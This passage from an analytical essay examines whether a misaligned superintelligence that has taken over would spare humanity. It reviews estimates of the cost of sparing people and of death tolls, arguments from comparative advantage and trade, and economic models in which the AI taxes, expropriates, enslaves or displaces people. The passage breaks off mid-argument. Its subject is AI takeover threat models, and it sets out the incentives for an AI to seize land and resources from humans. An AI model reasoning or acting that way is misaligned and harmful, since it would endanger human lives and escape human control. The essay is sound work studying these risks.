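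Such an AI would lose more by delaying, because the expansion of space carries galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that each year of waiting loses about one part in 5 billion of the universe we could still affect. That is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. Ord thinks the proportion matters more than the number for most purposes. A year's wait would make up for the loss if it made the AI's spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster.

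In a reply to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano treated delay as an AI's main loss from sparing humanity. He guessed that an AI could gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. An AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, which Christiano considers a likelier and more important cause of death than collectors around the Sun. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI down by closer to a month than a year. At Ord's rate, an AI delayed by a month would lose about one part in 60 billion of its resources, well within Christiano's range, which corresponds to delays of roughly two days to five years.

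How much an AI would have to give up to spare humanity also depends on what it wants to preserve. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, separates several possibilities in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) and in the discussion beneath it. Saving the planet itself, by moving most of the growth into space, would probably delay the AI by less than a year and sacrifice less than a billionth of its resources. Saving only the people would take less. The AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause for perhaps a few weeks while it moved everyone in, and then let the oceans boil. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only about a trillionth of its resources, but Greenblatt counts this as death if a person would still object to it after thinking it over. People in the shelters would survive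 but lose almost everything else that coexistence could mean.

The AI would also have to stop the survivors from building a rival AI. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them. One reader of his post replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and that the guards would need little energy compared with that person's body.

All these estimates assume that the AI is in no hurry. Suppose instead that two hostile AIs have equal industry and each doubles it every month. If one stops for a month to move people into shelters, it ends up with half as much industry as its rival. A three-day pause leaves it with about 7% less, which could decide a war. If both paused, they would lose almost nothing, but neither can safely pause alone. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

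Soares doesn't expect long struggles over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. The AIs might also agree to pause together if each could check that the others had stopped. In either case, an AI would again give up little by sparing people, and their survival would depend mostly on whether the AI in charge had any wish to keep them alive.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

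Christiano argues that even slight concern for people could lead an AI to spare them, because they would need so little. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and humans spend far more than that on protecting the environment, honouring gods they doubt exist and treating fictional characters well. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways it could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. He could see putting the chance of this as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

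Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But it might satisfy that preference by building an improved imitation of them, which he counts as killing the originals. He thinks making an AI care slightly about actual people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

Sparing humanity would take few of an AI's resources, but this is not entirely reassuring, because the AI could just as easily act on other slight preferences, including cruel ones. One LessWrong reader asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness shouldn't also have a trillionth part of pleasure in its enemies' suffering. That reader might rather die than live under whatever mixture the AI turned out to have.

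A more basic objection is that slight concern for humans need not lead an AI to give them even a slight share of resources. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. The shopper buys peaches every time, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might care about humans and still prefer to use every star for something else.

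A comment on the version of the notes that Redwood Research published shows how much this matters, although its writer was illustrating the opposite point. The writer imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for each human it kills and gains 1,000 units for each star it can use. It would lose 8 billion units by killing everyone, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid that, which is far more than the solar system is worth to it. But if a galaxy has 100 billion stars, Ord's rate of loss is about 9,500 stars a second, so the AI would accept a delay of at most about 14 minutes to spare humanity.

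Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of concern, in which the AI would give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, whatever else it could do with them. He points out that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge acts by the total good they do, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another reader found it absurd to expect a superintelligence to be so insensitive to large numbers, since the same insensitivity would damage many of its other abilities. Greenblatt doesn't think it's obvious that advanced minds would care only about how the universe's matter ends up arranged.

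The objection seems right about an AI that adds up value across the whole universe, because the larger the universe is, the less 8 billion people count. It is weaker against an AI that won't kill people when sparing them requires little sacrifice. This refusal is closer to a rule about how to act than to a fondness for humans, and such an AI resembles the one Carlsmith would like companies to build, which judges actions rather than outcomes. People often act on rules like this, so an intelligent mind can have them. It is much less certain that AI training produces them, and if it doesn't, being easy to spare gives people little protection.

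### How many people would die

Greenblatt also estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs had already taken over. His answer is about half of everyone alive, on average, with a 25% chance that nobody survives. These figures are judgements, not measurements, and he calls his own notes low-effort and very speculative. He considers three causes of death:

- Industrial expansion: the AI's growth destroys the conditions people need. He gives a 25% chance that this kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.
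- The takeover itself: the AI kills people in order to win or to keep power. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects this to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.
- Hostility: the AI actively wants people dead, or wants to change them in ways that amount to killing them. He gives this an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of killing everyone.

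The three chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another 26 percentage points and brings the average death toll to about half of humanity.

His estimate of the danger from expansion depends most on whether the AI would care even slightly about people. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20% likely that such a motive would fail. It could fail because the AI was impatient, was racing against rivals, or never got round to such a minor priority. This leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He then lowers the danger to 25% to account for AIs that care much more about people and AIs that don't want to expand quickly.

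In Greenblatt's account, an AI might spare humanity out of kindness or because it expects something in return. Others who want humans to survive, such as aliens the AI might meet later, could reward it. It could also engage in acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other would want because each predicts that the other will do the same. In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would itself care enough at only about 35%, and the chance that trade would give it enough incentive at about 75%, provided that the AI takes such trade seriously and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

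If those two chances were independent, they would give an 84% chance of at least one motive, close to Greenblatt's original 85%. Someone who rules out trade is left with only the 35% chance of concern. Even if concern were enough 85% of the time, it would then save people from expansion in only about 30% of cases. Greenblatt's optimism therefore depends heavily on buyers whom nobody has ever observed. The reader who imagined the AI with a price for each human gave a 10–15% chance of slight concern from all sources, and only 1% from training. In the later comment, Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic, raising the chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%.

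John Clark Levin expects a more divided outcome than Greenblatt does, in which either very few people die or almost everyone does. He argues that people would fight back if an AI began boiling the oceans, and would either defeat it early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise very fast. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh sparing people against gaining galaxies at all, since today's models tend to defy humans when they are hallucinating or have slipped into a malicious persona.

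These are good reasons to doubt that an AI would boil the oceans while housing billions of survivors. They are weaker if the AI has already disarmed everyone, because people could then do little to protect the oceans. Greenblatt's average of 50% could also come from a mixture of very mild and very deadly futures, so it doesn't imply that half of humanity would die in any particular one.

Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die. He appears to get this by counting only takeovers that kill more than 1% of people. If half of people die on average in the 8% case, then (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is 89%. This leaves out takeovers that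 kill almost nobody, which would be the most likely outcome if the AI cared slightly about people.

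## Whether gains from trade would protect humans

An AI with no concern for people might still leave them alone if they had something to sell it. Comparative advantage is economists' standard reason to expect that they would. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if its opportunity cost, meaning what it gives up to do the task, is lower than its trading partner's. Even a producer that is worse than everyone else at everything has a comparative advantage in something.

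Yudkowsky doesn't think trade would save humans, but his MIRI essay on sunlight explains gains from trade using two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either 10 hot dogs or 15 buns. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 30 hot dogs (18 hours) and 30 buns (8 hours): 26 hours | 30 hot dogs (30 hours) and 30 buns (20 hours): 50 hours |
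| With trade | 15 hot dogs (9 hours) and 60 buns (16 hours): 25 hours | 45 hot dogs: 45 hours |

Freedonia sends Sylvania 30 buns in return for 15 hot dogs, and both countries end up with what they wanted. The trade saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five, even though Freedonia is better at making both foods. To make one more hot dog, Freedonia has to give up 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so both gain from trading at any rate between those two.

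Suppose Freedonia becomes 1,000 times faster at everything. The opportunity costs stay the same, so Sylvania can still save its five hours, but Freedonia now saves only 3.6 seconds. If placing the order takes a Freedonian longer than that, Freedonia will make its own hot dogs. Trade can still produce a gain when the gap in ability is vast, but the stronger side's share can become so small that a small inconvenience outweighs it.

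The calculation also assumes that both countries go on existing however little they produce, that each keeps the land and equipment it started with, and that neither can rob the other. If Sylvania dislikes the price, it can therefore go back to making its own lunch in 50 hours, so trade can't leave it worse off than that. Humanity already feeds itself without a superintelligence, so if all three assumptions held, trading with one wouldn't make humanity as a whole poorer than it is today. Most of the dispute is about whether they would hold.

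### Whether scarce computing power would leave work for people

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith applies comparative advantage to a world where AI does every job better than people. He starts with a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from deals. An AI can run many copies of itself, so it isn't short of time in the same way, but each copy needs computing power (compute), which is limited and which human brains don't use. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* makes the same case more briefly, comparing AI's limited compute to people's limited time.

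In Smith's example, an AI can use one unit of compute to provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. If the AI sees the patient and the doctor sits idle, they produce $1,000 between them. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, they produce $2,200.

The doctor keeps this job only while compute is expensive. If the compute for an AI appointment costs $900, the patient gains $100 by choosing the AI, so the doctor can't charge more than $100. If the price falls below $800, the patient is better off paying for the AI than seeing the doctor for free. Steve Newman makes a similar point in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, his reply to Smith. He wouldn't want a human surgeon if an AI's operations succeeded more often. He adds that an AI could finish many jobs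 in less time than it takes to explain them to a person.

Smith says his argument holds no matter how plentiful compute becomes. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more on AI's best uses, which makes it more expensive to divert AI to anything else. This is a good reason to think the price of compute will stay above zero, but human doctors need that price to stay high. Over the past 50 years, computers have become far more valuable to the world while the price of a single calculation has collapsed, and the same could happen with AI.

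Smith's better argument is that chips are hard to make. He cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as evidence that compute will stay scarce even if energy is cheap. That scarcity could keep people in work for some time, but it is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which would presumably also be better than people at designing chip factories.

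Smith reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, and stressed that he had only meant that well-paid work for nearly everyone was possible. That outcome would require some limit on AI that didn't also apply to people. He suggested reading the essay as a case for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

Séb Krier, who works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind, later defended a related view. He built a small web tool that divides work between ten humans and ten AIs. In it, even when the AIs are far better at everything, total output is highest if the humans do some of the work, such as making furniture or giving one another therapy. Critics objected that nobody would stop at ten AIs, and that an AI has no use for furniture or therapy. Krier accepts that comparative advantage isn't enough to ensure people do well.

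Krier's fuller argument is that people will have work as long as a human and an AI together do even slightly better than the AI alone. He expects this to last about 10 to 20 years, until human involvement only makes results worse, compute is abundant, other bottlenecks have gone and nobody wants anything from a human. He also assumes that the AI economy will go on serving humans afterwards. His argument therefore concerns jobs in a world that people still control, and gives little reason to think that trade would protect humans from an AI with goals of its own.

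Some work might last longer because customers want a human to do it. *What Will Remain for People to Do* gives such preferences, in addition to comparative advantage, as a reason paid work would survive even if machines could do everything. But the customers would have to be people with money, since an indifferent AI wouldn't pay extra for a human to do the work.

### A wage too low to live on

A comparative advantage gives a person something useful to do. But it doesn't determine what people will earn, how many jobs there will be or who will receive the gains, as *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026) points out.

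Suppose a quarter of an acre of land grows just enough food for one worker, whose labour is worth $20,000 a year to an employer. Covered with solar panels, the plot could produce about 100,000 kilowatt-hours a year, enough for ten machines that each draw a little over a kilowatt. If each machine earns $6,000 a year after covering wear and its share of the panels' cost, the plot can earn $60,000 a year from machines, and a farmer who wants to rent it has to match that. A year's food for the worker therefore costs at least $60,000, so she starves even though she has a job and is paid the full value of her labour.

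Each machine in this example is less productive than the worker, but the machines outbid her because the land that feeds one person can power ten of them.

In the economist Anton Korinek's framework, which the Darden School of Business summarises, people and intelligent machines both contribute labour and use up scarce resources such as food and electricity. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz consider one future in which the rich enhance themselves until they are effectively another species, and another in which autonomous machines separate from humanity altogether. In both, the more productive group takes a growing share of the resources and pushes most ordinary people below subsistence. Korinek thinks an economy of machines could work without any humans, so the machines' owners, or the machines themselves, wouldn't have to keep people alive as customers.

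The worker would be safe if she owned the plot and nobody could take it from her. She could farm it herself, or rent it out for $60,000, spend that on food and keep her wages. Comparative advantage protects Sylvania because Sylvania has its own fields, but it doesn't protect a Sylvanian who has none. Most people today own no farmland, so they would need some other asset that rose in value along with land, or an income from the government.

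Machines would have to spread very widely before farmland became this scarce. Until then, they would probably make food cheaper, because they could do the farming. Falling wages alone therefore need not cause hunger, but they become dangerous when machines also compete for the resources people need.

Smith accepts that this could happen with energy. If AI's owners could always turn more energy into more compute, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. He compares this to India in the late nineteenth century, where cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions. But he expects governments to tax AI's owners or limit their energy use. Newman rightly replies that the argument then depends on politics rather than economics. A superintelligence that governments couldn't overrule would remove that political protection too.

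### What happened to the horses

*Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asks where exactly the model fails for horses. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but owners sold many of them for meat. According to a reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a LessWrong post by Sherrinford, the United States had about 20 million horses in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959. The number has since recovered to about 6.65 million, which the reader attributes partly to people who enjoy riding.

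Horse numbers fell even though, as Smith notes, calories were getting cheaper. Horses became too expensive because their stables took up city land and people had to spend time looking after them. Cheap food likewise wouldn't guarantee that people could afford to live if housing or another necessity became scarce.

Maxwell Tabarrok argued in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* that people would keep valuable work. He often heard the objection that AI could displace people as engines displaced horses, and he replied in *What About The Horses?* (2025) that the two cases differ in three ways. Engines could replace horses completely, whereas people and AIs aren't perfect substitutes. People become more productive as technology improves because they can use it, and horses can't. And people own the AIs, so they will spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make.

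The first two differences are good reasons not to expect the AI of the next few years to make human labour worthless. They are weaker reasons in the case of a superintelligence, which would do nearly every task better than people and might do it best without a person directing it. The third difference could still protect people then, but only while they actually own the AIs.

Sherrinford has a different objection to the horse comparison, which is that horses didn't trade with their owners, so what happened to them doesn't contradict David Ricardo's argument for trade. Ricardo, the economist who made comparative advantage famous, imagined that England needed 220 hours of work to produce one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needed 170. If they specialise, they can produce more in total, and neither will accept a price that leaves it worse off than supplying itself. This works only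 if each country can choose to be left alone, and horses never had that choice.

Sherrinford imagines an evil twin of Ricardo, in whose model the dictator of England conquers Portugal. The dictator still has a reason to give each country the work it does at the lowest opportunity cost. But whether the Portuguese benefit depends entirely on what the dictator wants. Because they must obey or die, they can no longer refuse a bad deal and live on what they make for themselves.

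What happened to horses is therefore evidence about workers who are owned by someone else. A herd that owned its pasture and could defend it would have lost nothing when farmers bought tractors. People would be in the horses' position if a superintelligence controlled them or the resources they need to live. Yudkowsky expects this to happen, while Smith mostly assumes it won't.

### Ants, and partners made to order

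Another common reply to hopes of trading with AI is that people don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts concludes that this is because people can't tell ants what they want done or what they would pay for it, and that the difference in power has little to do with it.

Grace estimates what ants could earn if they could understand people. A colony of a million eats about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, so she guesses people could hire it for $5. By comparison, a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. Meat ants can strip a small animal at about 70 g a day, which is more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. The ants would have an even bigger advantage inside pipes and wall cavities, where people can't reach. A stronger party could kill the ants and take their food, but couldn't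 force them to clean.

This is a good answer to the claim that a large gap in power rules out trade. We could make some very useful trades with ants even if all we could tell them was "Go over there and we won't kill you." An AI could talk to people, and it wouldn't need to share all its concepts with them to strike a deal.

But people would hire ants because engineers can't build anything that does the work as well. If engineers could make an ant-sized robot that cleaned the cafeteria for a dollar's worth of electricity, nobody would pay ants $5 in sugar to do it, even if the ants could speak English. Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to people, since ants can do many things that people can't.

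Yudkowsky bases his case against trade on the same point. To sell Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77, you would need him to value it at more than $77 and to have no cheaper way to get one. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could turn $77 worth of sunlight into something a superintelligence valued more than what it could make from the same sunlight.

Some rough figures support him. A good maize crop stores about 0.3% of the sunlight that falls on the field as edible grain, while ordinary solar panels turn about 20% into electricity. A person's body uses about 100 watts, so feeding one person on maize takes around 33 kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels would turn the same sunlight into nearly 7 kilowatts of electricity, enough to run a few of today's AI chips. Feeding the person would be the better use of that sunlight only if they produced more of what the AI wanted than those chips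 could. That may still be true in many jobs now, but it would be very surprising if it stayed true once the chips were running a superintelligence with robots.

One of Sherrinford's readers thinks human help could even have negative value. Suppose you have $77 worth of ingredients and a toddler offers to make dinner. You might refuse at any price, since you would have to supervise the cooking and could still lose the ingredients. Another reader answers that this depends on what else you could do with the evening, and that nobody yet knows what a superintelligence would give up by doing its own chores. That leaves some room for trade, but only in tasks where mistakes do little harm and the AI doesn't have to supervise.

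The AI would also need time to build its better partners. Grace points out that AI might become very powerful well before it could do everything people do, and people could have niche uses in the meantime. They could also offer to move out of the way so that the AI didn't have to fight them. This requires no skill, but an AI would give them no more in return than it would lose by fighting, and it would lose less as it got stronger.

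### Three different claims about trade

People arguing about trade with a superintelligence often don't distinguish between the claims that trade is possible, that humans would earn enough from it to live on, and that an AI would gain more by trading than by taking what humans have.

Trade is possible if both sides can communicate, their opportunity costs differ and the gain is worth the trouble. An AI that still depended on human workers would easily meet these conditions, and a more capable one might meet them for a few tasks. Grace's argument and the hot dog example are both good reasons to accept that trade would be possible, but that would be true even if an AI bought only one painting a year from one human, so people might benefit very little.

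To live on trade, people need either wages that keep up with the price of food and housing or resources of their own. One of Sherrinford's readers thinks an AI would probably hire humans for something, but doubts that it would pay subsistence wages except in an early transitional period. The reader finds it very implausible that there would be enough such jobs for everyone now alive. This seems right about people who own nothing, but it is too pessimistic about people who own land or shares in AI companies, if somebody enforces their ownership.

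Coexistence with an indifferent AI would depend on the claim that it would rather trade than take, which is the hardest claim to defend. Suppose the worker in the quarter-acre example now owns the plot. An AI that hires her can gain at most $20,000 a year, even if it pays her almost nothing. If it takes the plot, it gains $60,000 a year. Taking is better by at least $40,000 a year, so even if overcoming her resistance cost the AI $400,000, it would recover that within ten years. Comparative advantage can't settle this comparison, because the theorem assumes that nobody can take the plot.

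Two groups can trade with each other and still fight over land. European colonists bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans for generations, and took most of their land anyway. Sherrinford accepts that Europeans could grow richer by trading peacefully, but they might grow richer still by taking the land, and one group's respect for another's property may not last once their relative strength changes. A conqueror could also take the land, force people to keep working it, and decide how much to leave them. Economists study that last choice with models of theft and taxation.

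## When a stronger AI would tax people and when it would take everything

In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (revised June 2026), the economist Henry Thompson works out when a stronger AI would leave people enough to keep them producing. The AI in his model is indifferent to people and wants to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which people own, so it must buy or steal it. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time and asks what the AI would do.

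### Punishment and escape

At first, governments can still punish the AI by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing power, or keeping a deposit it had posted for good behaviour. Punishment deters theft only if it would leave the AI worse off than paying for the zinc and people would actually carry it out. If a theft costs people 10 and punishing it would cost them 15, they will let it go, and an AI that foresees this will steal. Thompson compares this to ordinary crime, which societies partly tolerate because catching every thief would cost too much. An AI might exploit that tolerance by stealing often, in amounts too small to be worth punishing. Thompson's game has only one round, so it leaves out repeated theft.

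Next, suppose the AI is too strong for any government to stop, but it has equally strong rivals nearby. People can't resist it, but they can move some of their zinc production into a rival's territory. If the AI takes everything, it gets one large haul and then loses most of its victims. If it cares enough about later years, it will take less so that they stay.

Thompson gets this idea from a theory of local government. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) argued that people reveal which public services they want by choosing where to live. A family with children might pick a suburb that spends heavily on schools, while someone else might prefer one with a golf course. The extreme version of the theory assumes that people can move freely, know what every community offers and have many to choose from. It also assumes that they live on dividends, so they don't have to look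 for work.

People living among rival superintelligences would probably have few of these advantages. Farms and mines can't move, and an AI could close its borders. Thompson accepts that people would have no escape if the AIs colluded. A rival would also need a reason to let people in. Thompson suggests that a rival might steal less because it had little demand for zinc, but such a rival would also gain little from admitting zinc producers.

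Leeson (2007) points out in *Trading with Bandits* that a boycott works against a violent partner when the strong side stays in one place and the weak side can leave. With AI, the reverse is more likely, because an AI can copy itself to another data centre far more easily than a city of ten million people can move.

### A ruler with a stake in what people produce

In Thompson's third situation, a single AI rules and nobody can leave. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993), which Thompson relies on here, explains why people might prefer a bandit who never goes away. In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but also fought off roving bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to them. A roving bandit takes whatever he finds and leaves, but a stationary bandit will be back next year, so he wants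 his victims to have something to tax. Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf.

The stationary bandit still takes as much as he can, raising taxes until a further increase would discourage so much work that he would collect less. If that rate is a third of income, he also gets a third of any growth, so he will spend a dollar on roads or policing only if it raises national income by at least three dollars. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved that a ruling majority that also earns income in the market always takes less than such a ruler.

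Thompson turns Olson's argument into a comparison between two streams of income. The AI can collect a tax T every year, or it can take a single haul S now and collect a smaller amount s in every later year, because people who have lost everything produce less. The discount factor d is how much the AI values the next year against this one. The two streams are worth

T + dT + d<sup>2</sup>T + … = T ÷ (1 − d) if it taxes, and

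S + ds + d<sup>2</sup>s + … = S + ds ÷ (1 − d) if it takes everything.

Taxing is at least as good when the first is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives T ≥ (1 − d)S + ds, which rearranges to

d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose the haul is 100, the tax is 30 and the AI can collect 5 a year after taking everything. Then d must be at least 70 ÷ 95, or about 0.74.

Thompson expects an AI to pass this test easily. A digital AI can keep backups and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. Human rulers often fail the test. Olson notes that a king who expects to last only one more year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year, so subjects had good reason to want their king to live long.

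But the discount factor also depends on the AI's risk of being replaced and on how fast it can grow. If the AI thinks there is a 30% chance each year that a rival will replace it, it can't value next year's tax at more than 0.7 of this year's, and it will take everything. Fast growth also lowers the discount factor. If the AI can double its industry in a year, a tonne of zinc now is worth two tonnes next year, and the discount factor is about 0.5. With these numbers, taking everything is the better choice if growth is above about 36% a year. An AI that cares about the very distant future could therefore still strongly prefer resources now to resources later, especially in its first years.

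Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) raises a different objection, that Olson treats the settled ruler as something like a profit-maximiser. Stalin and Mao were settled rulers too. A superintelligence might well calculate better than either of them, and it would have no reason to starve a productive province out of ideology. So the objection seems weaker against an AI than against a human dictator, as long as the AI needs what people produce.

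Thompson adds that the AI might limit its own power. It could promise a fixed tax rate or a fair hearing before it took anything, so that people would invest more and it could tax them more later. Olson is less hopeful, because nobody in an autocracy can force the ruler to keep such promises. He found no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had always respected their subjects' property. An AI that didn't age would avoid the succession crises that ruined many dynasties, but people would still have no court to appeal to if it broke its promise.

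### When the AI can use the land itself

After Thompson's AI takes everything, its income still comes from people, who now work less. He doesn't consider what the AI could earn by clearing people off the land and using the land and materials itself. The following extension, which is not in his paper, changes only that assumption.

Let R be what the AI earns each year from its own use of what it took. R replaces s in the calculation, so taxing is at least as good only if

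T ≥ (1 − d)S + dR.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the haul and the AI's own yearly earnings, R. A more patient AI gives less weight to the haul and more to R. If the haul and R are both greater than the tax, T, their average is too, so no discount factor can make taxing the better choice. The table keeps the earlier numbers and adds R = 50.

| Discount factor | Tax people: 30 every year | Take 100, then collect 5 a year from people | Take 100, then earn 50 a year without them |
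|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 105 | 150 |
| 0.74 | 115 | 114 | 242 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 145 | 550 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 595 | 5,050 |

In Thompson's version, the AI's patience protects people. But once the AI can earn 50 a year without them, it takes everything however patient it is, and greater patience makes taking everything even more attractive. If R is below T but close to it, patience can still protect people, but the AI needs much more of it. The discount factor has to be at least 0.875 when R = 20 and about 0.986 when R = 29.

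Thompson writes that the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't leave, and that the AI is short-sighted. If R is greater than T, the first two conditions are enough.

The tax, T, can't be more than people produce beyond what they need to live, and the AI would have to leave them some of that surplus as a reason to work. R has no such limit because it depends on how good the AI's machines are. Thompson expects people to remain worth taxing because of comparative advantage, but that argument omits what the AI gives up by letting them occupy the land. On the quarter-acre plot in the earlier example, machines earned three times what the worker produced, so no tax on her could have matched their earnings.

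But R would probably start low, because the AI would have to build the machines first. It would presumably put them on the best sites, so it might tax farmers in one valley while clearing another for solar panels. As machines got cheaper, it would become worth clearing more places. Taxation could therefore be temporary, lasting some years or decades.

The extension also affects a proposal in AI safety. Some researchers want to give AIs only short-term goals, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI has more reason to take everything at once. He is right if the AI needs people, but otherwise a short-sighted AI can be safer when taking everything means fighting a costly war. Suppose that R = 50 and the war costs the AI 200. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would lose 50 by taking everything,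 so it would rather collect taxes worth 60. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would get 4,850 after paying for the war, against 3,000 from taxes, so it would fight.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last situation, an AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs are competing for the same zinc, so it has no reason to preserve people for later. But it can't steal zinc that nobody has produced yet, so people can produce only what they need and offer to make more if the AI pays first.

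Leeson found this arrangement in west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to get ivory, rubber and beeswax for export. They usually had better guns than the villagers and could leave before anyone gathered to chase them. Villagers protected themselves by keeping little in store. They took cloth, tobacco and alcohol on credit, used them up quickly so that nobody could take them back, and collected the ivory or rubber afterwards. Traders sometimes waited months or years for delivery, and in the meantime they wanted the villagers to stay alive and had a reason to stop other caravans from robbing them. By the end of the century, producers in the remote interior were supplying nearly $4 million of exports a year through Angola alone.

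In Thompson's version, the AI pays in advance if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. If the zinc is worth 25 to it on arrival and it could gain 20 now by doing something else, it pays when its discount factor for the wait is at least 0.8. Otherwise it ignores people, and they remain poor.

Thompson calls this the bleakest of his situations. But if the AI is patient enough, people get the full gains from trade, whereas the long-lived ruler taxes them. They do better here because Thompson lets them choose how much to produce before the AI acts, a choice they don't have under the ruler. A ruler who could force people to work would take that choice away.

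Withholding goods did little to protect African villages from caravans that wanted slaves, because villagers couldn't leave people uncollected in the forest as they could rubber. Leeson notes that these credit agreements rarely appear in records from the first half of the century, when slaves were still a major export, but often appear in later ones. Villages whose wealth was in people and livestock also demanded tribute from visiting traders, and the payments from peaceful traders partly made up for what violent ones stole.

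An AI that wanted land, metal or energy would be more like the slavers than the rubber traders. People have already built cities, power stations and mines, so they can't begin by producing almost nothing, as Thompson's game requires. The caravans also relied on local people to find elephants and tap rubber, but a superintelligence with robots could mine its own zinc, so people would gain nothing by refusing to dig it up.

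### Slavery and bribes

Thompson treats possible enslavement by the AI as a version of the single ruler, since a slave-owner also profits from a healthy and productive workforce. A patient AI would provide food, health care and education whenever they increased what it could extract, and it would avoid cruelty that reduced output. People would survive, but with no property and no say. Even survival would be secure mainly for those the AI expected to be productive, because an owner who cares only about output has no reason to feed someone too old or ill to work.

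The AI would also need a reason to keep slaves. Olson observes that hunter-gatherer bands had little or no incentive to keep them, because a captive couldn't produce enough beyond his own food to support a guard. A superintelligence might need few resources to guard people. But if machines could use the same food and land to produce more than the captives did, it too would have little or no incentive to keep them, and its self-interest would no longer protect anyone.

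Thompson also discusses an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting the air. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. This follows Ronald Coase, who showed that a polluter and its neighbours can reach a deal if bargaining is easy enough and the neighbours lose more from the pollution than the polluter gains. People would be willing to pay more to stop worse damage.

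But being willing to pay isn't enough. Suppose cleaner production would cost the AI 10 a year, and the pollution costs people 1,000. People would give up almost everything they have to stop it, but the AI will agree only if what they give is worth at least 10 to the AI. Thompson assumes that this AI is self-sufficient, so people's money, labour and zinc may be worth nothing to it. And if people did own something the AI wanted, it could take that and keep polluting.

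*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a market that might stop a paperclip maximiser. As paperclips piled up, each extra one would be worth less to the AI, while everyone else would gain more and more from stopping it, until their combined bids exceeded the AI's. The paper notes that this assumes a roughly level playing field, on which agents have to take one another's welfare into account. That assumption would fail for a superintelligence that could ignore the market.

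Besides moving out of the AI's way, people could promise not to sabotage its machines or offer to share knowledge it didn't yet have. The promise would be worth only as much as the trouble people could cause, and the knowledge would lose its value once the AI had it. An AI could also learn to threaten pollution it had no other reason to produce, so that people would pay it not to.

### An AI that fears its own helpers

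An indifferent AI might also stay weak to protect itself. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a "jungle" economy in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. If a paperclip AI is stronger than every person and can always use more resources, it takes everything. Gans then asks how it would become that strong.

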